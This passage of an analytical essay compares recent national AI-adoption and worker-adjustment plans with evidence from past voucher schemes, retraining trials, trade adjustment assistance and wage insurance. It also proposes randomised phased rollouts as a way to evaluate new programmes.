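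The task force also suggested that cultural reticence may hold back adoption as much as structural barriers do. It cites a Pew survey of Americans' views on AI, which doesn't measure whether those views slow adoption by companies. NVIDIA, which sells AI chips, and OpenAI, which had a policy chief on the panel, would both gain from a finding that the country should adopt AI faster.

By December, the task force had made further proposals, and SCSP lists 19 recommendations that it wants governments and others to design or carry out within 12 to 24 months. This deadline resembles Kotter's urgency, but the task force's findings don't establish that urgency, since it found that AI has not caused mass unemployment and that its effect on jobs remains unclear. The proposals for workers include paid entry-level residencies, AI-specific adjustment assistance, portable learning accounts and help with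 relocation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action*. None has been enacted or has confirmed government funding.

### Why a country is not a large firm

Change-management frameworks are written for employers, who can move staff between teams, make training compulsory, rewrite procedures and ask staff to explain the plan back. A minister can do none of this to a self-employed plumber or a family bakery. Kotter's guiding coalition needs the trust of top management, but a country has no top management, and its ministers may leave office before the plan finishes. Governments have tools that firms lack, including taxes, grants, regulations and unemployment benefits, but the frameworks include no advice on using them.

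A national vision is also harder to turn into a useful goal. Liz Kendall, the minister who published the British response, wanted to make Britain the fastest adopter of AI in the G7. That target measures adoption rather than performance, so Britain could meet it even if firms gained nothing from the AI they bought.

The most important difference between a firm's results and a country's is what happens to workers who lose their jobs. Suppose a firm has 100 staff who each produce one unit a day, and AI lets 80 of them do all the work. Output per worker at the firm rises by 25%, and its managers can fairly report a success. The firm's accounts look the same whatever happens to the 20 who leave, but national output depends on what work they find. If all of them find jobs as productive as their old ones, it rises from 100 units to 120. It rises to 110 if half of them do and the rest stay out of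 work, and it stays at 100 if none of them find work.

In 1993, Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan reported that long-serving workers in Pennsylvania who had lost their jobs when their employers got into trouble were still earning about 25% less years later than they would otherwise have earned. A change-management framework that ends with new habits becoming part of the company's culture does not help people who no longer work there.

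Even a good trial can mislead a government if it looks only at the people in the programme, because it counts a job that moves from one jobseeker to another as a new job. Bruno Crépon, Esther Duflo and colleagues showed this in France with a programme that helped unemployed young graduates find work. They randomly varied the share of eligible jobseekers who got help across 235 local employment offices, from none to all. After eight months, those who got help were more likely to have a stable job, but part of their gain came at the expense of other jobseekers nearby. The gain had faded after a year.

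No researcher has tested Kotter's steps, ADKAR or any similar framework on a nation, and a proper test is hardly possible because nobody can assign 40 countries to different frameworks. Some individual findings from workplaces may still apply to nations. When Tom Tyler surveyed people in Chicago in the 1980s, those who thought the police and courts used fair procedures were more willing to accept their authority, which resembles the finding on fair process at work. The workplace findings apply most directly to the Australian plan, which covers a government acting as an employer. For the other plans, better evidence comes from programmes that governments have already run.

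### What business adoption schemes achieved

Help to Grow: Digital is the closest British precedent for subsidising small firms' software. From January 2022 the government offered to pay them half the price of approved products, up to £5,000. It expected 100,000 firms to benefit over three years but closed the scheme after about a year, when about 1% of that number had redeemed a voucher. The scheme initially covered only a few kinds of software, and firms had to be buying that kind for the first time.

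Low take-up matters as much as a weak effect. Even if the software had raised output by 10% at every firm that redeemed a voucher, the average gain across the 100,000 intended firms would have been 0.1%. A discount may not be enough, partly because a firm that can't think of a use for a tool won't want it at half price. In the British government's survey of firms, 71% cited the lack of an identified use for AI as a barrier. Canada's programme offers a different kind of finance, so the British result doesn't predict that it will fail, but a low number of applications would be an early warning.

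Vouchers can change what firms do, at least for a while. In the Creative Credits trial around Manchester, run by the innovation foundation Nesta, small firms applied for £4,000 vouchers to spend on services such as design and video, and the organisers chose 150 winners by lottery. The winners carried out more innovation projects and their sales grew faster over the next six months. After a year the researchers found no significant difference between winners and unsuccessful applicants, so evaluating the scheme only at six months would have made it look like a success.

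Britain has also tried to test such schemes systematically through the Business Basics Programme, which began in 2018 with about £9 million and funded 32 projects on how to persuade small firms to adopt existing technology and management practices. Several were randomised trials of workshops, mentoring and similar methods. The organisers struggled to recruit firms and keep them reporting, particularly once the pandemic began, so many trials were too small to detect realistic effects. The trials produced more evidence about what firms intended or tried than about productivity.

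The programme's difficulties are themselves a useful result. If small firms won't spend a few hours on a free workshop that researchers have worked hard to advertise, a national campaign will probably struggle to reach them too. The firms that attend are likely to be keener than the rest, so their results may overstate what other firms would gain.

The United States has relied more on advisers who visit factories. The Manufacturing Extension Partnership funds centres in every state that help smaller manufacturers with equipment, quality and production methods. In 1999 Ronald Jarmin used census records to compare plants that had used extension services with similar plants that had not. Between 1987 and 1992, labour productivity grew between 3.4% and 16% more at the client plants, depending on the method. This is better evidence than the centres' own surveys, which ask clients how many sales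 and jobs the advice produced. However, managers who ask for help may be more ambitious than those who don't, which could explain part of the difference.

Later research is less uniform. Clifford Lipscomb and colleagues followed plants from 1997 to 2007 and found that results varied with the period, the method and the size of plant, with the clearest benefits at small plants. The general approach of sending advisers to firms fits the Indian and Colombian consulting trials, where practical help changed how firms worked. It is harder to expand than a website, because an adviser can visit only so many factories in a year.

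### What retraining and adjustment programmes achieved

The best results for workers come from sector-based training, in which a provider works with employers in one industry to train people for jobs those employers need to fill. In 2022 Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomised trials of such programmes for low-wage Americans and found that earnings rose by 12% to 34% after the training. Most of the gain came from people moving into better-paid industries and occupations rather than from more of them having a job.

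The gains lasted longest at Project QUEST in San Antonio, which trains people mainly for health care. Nine years after the trial began, people who had won a place earned about $5,000 a year more than those who had not. Results differed between providers, though. In WorkAdvance, a trial at four organisations, the provider that trained people for information technology jobs did well, while one that trained people for environmental clean-up work in New York made little difference.

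These programmes all screen applicants at the start, teach both occupational and soft skills, and provide support services, according to a National Academies committee cited in Work Shift's *Ensuring That AI Helps Workers*. The screening is a reason for caution about the trial results, which measure the effect on people whom a provider judged likely to finish. Such training is expensive. Year Up, which combines classes with a long internship for young adults, cost about $28,000 per person, of which employers paid more than half.

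A government could not assume that a larger programme would work as well. If local hospitals have 50 vacancies for technicians, training 50 people may help them all, but training 500 would leave them competing for the same 50 jobs. The participants were also mainly low-wage workers trying to earn more, whereas AI may displace people such as accountants in their fifties who are trying to keep their income. The trials took place before generative AI, which can now do some of the routine computer support work that providers trained people to do.

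General retraining has a weaker record. A randomised trial at 28 local agencies tested the main American programmes for jobseekers. Some people were offered basic help and one-to-one counselling, and others were also offered funding for training. After 30 months, the counselling had raised earnings but the offer of training funding had not. The follow-up may have been too short to show gains from training, since people earn less while they study. David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber pooled 207 studies of employment programmes from many countries and found that average effects were near zero in the first year and more positive two to three years after the programmes ended.

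Trade Adjustment Assistance is the American precedent for helping workers displaced by a particular cause. From the 1960s until Congress let it lapse in 2022, it offered retraining and longer unemployment benefits to people who lost their jobs to foreign competition. In 2012 Peter Schochet and colleagues compared participants with similar displaced workers and found that participants were still earning about $3,300 less in the fourth year. But eligible workers with good prospects may have taken a job at once, leaving the programme with people whose prospects were worse.

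Benjamin Hyman later used a better comparison. Government investigators decided whether each group of laid-off workers qualified, and some approved more cases than others. Because cases were assigned almost at random, he could compare workers who had lenient investigators with those who had strict ones. Approved workers earned about $50,000 more in total over ten years, although their annual advantage had disappeared by the end of that period. Training explained the lasting part of the gain better than the extra benefits did.

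*Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026) draws lessons for AI from the programme's history. Equitable Growth (2026), the research organisation that published the paper, says in its summary that the programme succeeded for the minority who received help but failed to reach most of the workers it was meant for. Proving that foreign trade caused a layoff was difficult, and an AI-specific version could be harder to administer because a company that cuts 50 jobs may have bought software, lost a customer and reorganised in the same year.

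Wage insurance pays displaced workers part of the difference between their old and new wages if they take a lower-paid job. Trade Adjustment Assistance offered workers aged 50 and over up to $10,000 in wage insurance over two years. Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared people just above and below the age limit. Eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned about $18,000 more over four years, and the extra taxes and lower benefits covered the cost of the programme.

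A Canadian trial in the 1990s was less encouraging. It offered displaced workers 75% of their lost earnings for up to two years if they found a full-time job within 26 weeks. The offer raised full-time employment by about four percentage points at the end of the 26 weeks, but the difference then faded. The trial used random assignment, a stronger method than an age limit, but it covered workers of all ages in another country's benefit system. Older workers may respond more because they expect a larger and more permanent cut in pay.

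| Programme | Design | Effect | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sector-based training | Randomised trials | Earnings up 12% to 34% | At least nine years at Project QUEST |
| Funding for general training | Randomised trial | No gain in earnings | Measured for 30 months |
| Trade Adjustment Assistance | Matched comparison | About $3,300 a year less | Measured for four years |
| Trade Adjustment Assistance | Natural experiment | About $50,000 more in total | Annual gain gone by year ten |
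| American wage insurance | Natural experiment | About $18,000 more in total | Measured for four years |
| Canadian earnings supplement | Randomised trial | About four points more in full-time work | Faded |

### Which recommendations rest on evaluations

Some recommendations in the plans resemble programmes that researchers have evaluated, but the plans seldom cite the evaluations. The table gives the nearest evidence for some of the main recommendations, whether or not the plan mentions it.

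| Recommendation | Nearest evidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| UK: share examples of AI uses and set up peer networks | The startup trial and group consulting in Colombia | Evaluations, though not of established British firms |
| UK: grants to test AI in live settings | Creative Credits | Evaluation of a smaller voucher, with a short-lived effect |
| UK: a skills and culture campaign for manufacturing | Hospital training trials and very weak studies of culture change | Some evidence for training, analogy for culture |
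| Australia: consult staff before decisions | Experiments on participation | Evaluations of attitudes, with mixed results for output |
| Canada: finance for small firms | Help to Grow: Digital | A warning about take-up, not a test of loans |
| US: adjustment assistance for AI | Trade Adjustment Assistance | Evaluations, which also show the problem of reach |
| US: paid residencies and more earning while learning | Sector-based training, including Year Up | Evaluations, if employers take part in the same way |
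| US: portable learning accounts | Britain's Individual Learning Accounts | Experience of abuse, with no good test of earnings |
| US: act within 12 to 24 months | None | Judgement |

Training providers can abuse learning accounts, a practical risk that trials of training would miss. Britain launched Individual Learning Accounts in 2000 to subsidise courses that people chose themselves. More than two million people opened one, but the government closed the scheme in late 2001 after abuse by some providers. An American version could avoid this with stricter checks on providers, but workers would still have to guess which skills employers will want. Sector-based programmes find this out by asking employers first.

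The worker proposals in the American plan are better supported than most of the advice on adoption, partly because economists have used tax records to study unemployed people for decades, while business support schemes often end before anyone has collected useful comparison data. The plans' advice on adoption relies on surveys of barriers and on claims about leadership and culture that come from individual firms.

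### Acting before the trials finish

Politicians can reply that they don't have ten years to wait for results. The co-chairs of the American task force wrote that waiting for a perfect picture "is itself a choice, and not the right one". Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) argues that uncertainty "is no excuse" for inaction. They are right that delay does harm, since somebody who loses a job in 2027 can't wait for a nine-year follow-up. Older evidence also already justifies some action, such as sector-based training.

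A new programme needs staff, offices and training providers, so it usually reaches some places before others. If officials choose the order at random, they can learn whether the programme works without delaying help.

Mexico staggered the rollout of a scheme that paid poor families to keep their children in school. In the late 1990s the government randomly chose 320 villages to start first and 186 to join about a year and a half later. Every village got the programme, and the later ones served as a comparison until they joined.

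A government could phase in adjustment assistance for AI in the same way. If it had 100 local employment offices and could equip 50 in the first year, it could choose those 50 by lottery and start the rest a year later. If the share of displaced workers back in a job after 12 months had a standard deviation of six percentage points between offices, comparing the two groups would have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 3.4 points. Because whole areas would start together, officials could also check whether people outside the programme lost jobs to those inside it, as happened in France.

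The comparison would normally end when the second group starts, which is too soon to see whether the effect lasts. One solution is to base eligibility on the date of job loss. Workers who lose a job in the first year in a late-starting area would get only the usual services, and officials could compare their earnings with those of workers in the early areas for as long as tax records exist. A real objection is that some people would miss out permanently, though the first year's budget would not have covered them.

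The task force's proposed triggers could serve the same purpose. It wants officials to set measurable thresholds in advance and expand support when the labour market crosses them. The thresholds would need to be local, because a single national one would start support everywhere at once and leave researchers nothing to compare. If support started when unemployment in an area's most exposed occupations rose above 6%, for example, researchers could compare areas at 6.1% with areas at 5.9%, which are likely to be similar in other ways. Local triggers would also send money first to the places that need it most, which addresses the complaint that a lottery ignores need.

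Current programmes could still adopt such designs. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, June 2026) reports on RAISE US, a non-profit founded by two members of the American task force, Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb. It has more than $500 million for education and training, starting in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah. The four states that agreed to take part are too few and too unusual to compare with the other 46. But a state with more suitable applicants than training places could allocate the places by lottery and track everyone who entered. Britain's £100 million fund for testing AI tools could do the same with firms that pass its quality checks.

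Free online courses are harder to evaluate because anyone can take one. The British government aims to give 10 million workers AI skills by 2030 and had delivered more than 1.7 million courses by April 2026. That number doesn't show how many people finished a course or whether it helped them at work. Officials could randomly choose which workers receive a personal invitation. If 15% of those invited take the course, compared with 5% of the others, and the invited group later earns £100 a year more on average, the course has raised earnings by about £1,000 for each extra person who took it, provided that the invitation had no other effect. If annual earnings have a standard deviation of £15,000, the trial would need about 350,000 people in each group. Very few companies employ that many people, but a government with tax records for the whole workforce could run such a trial.
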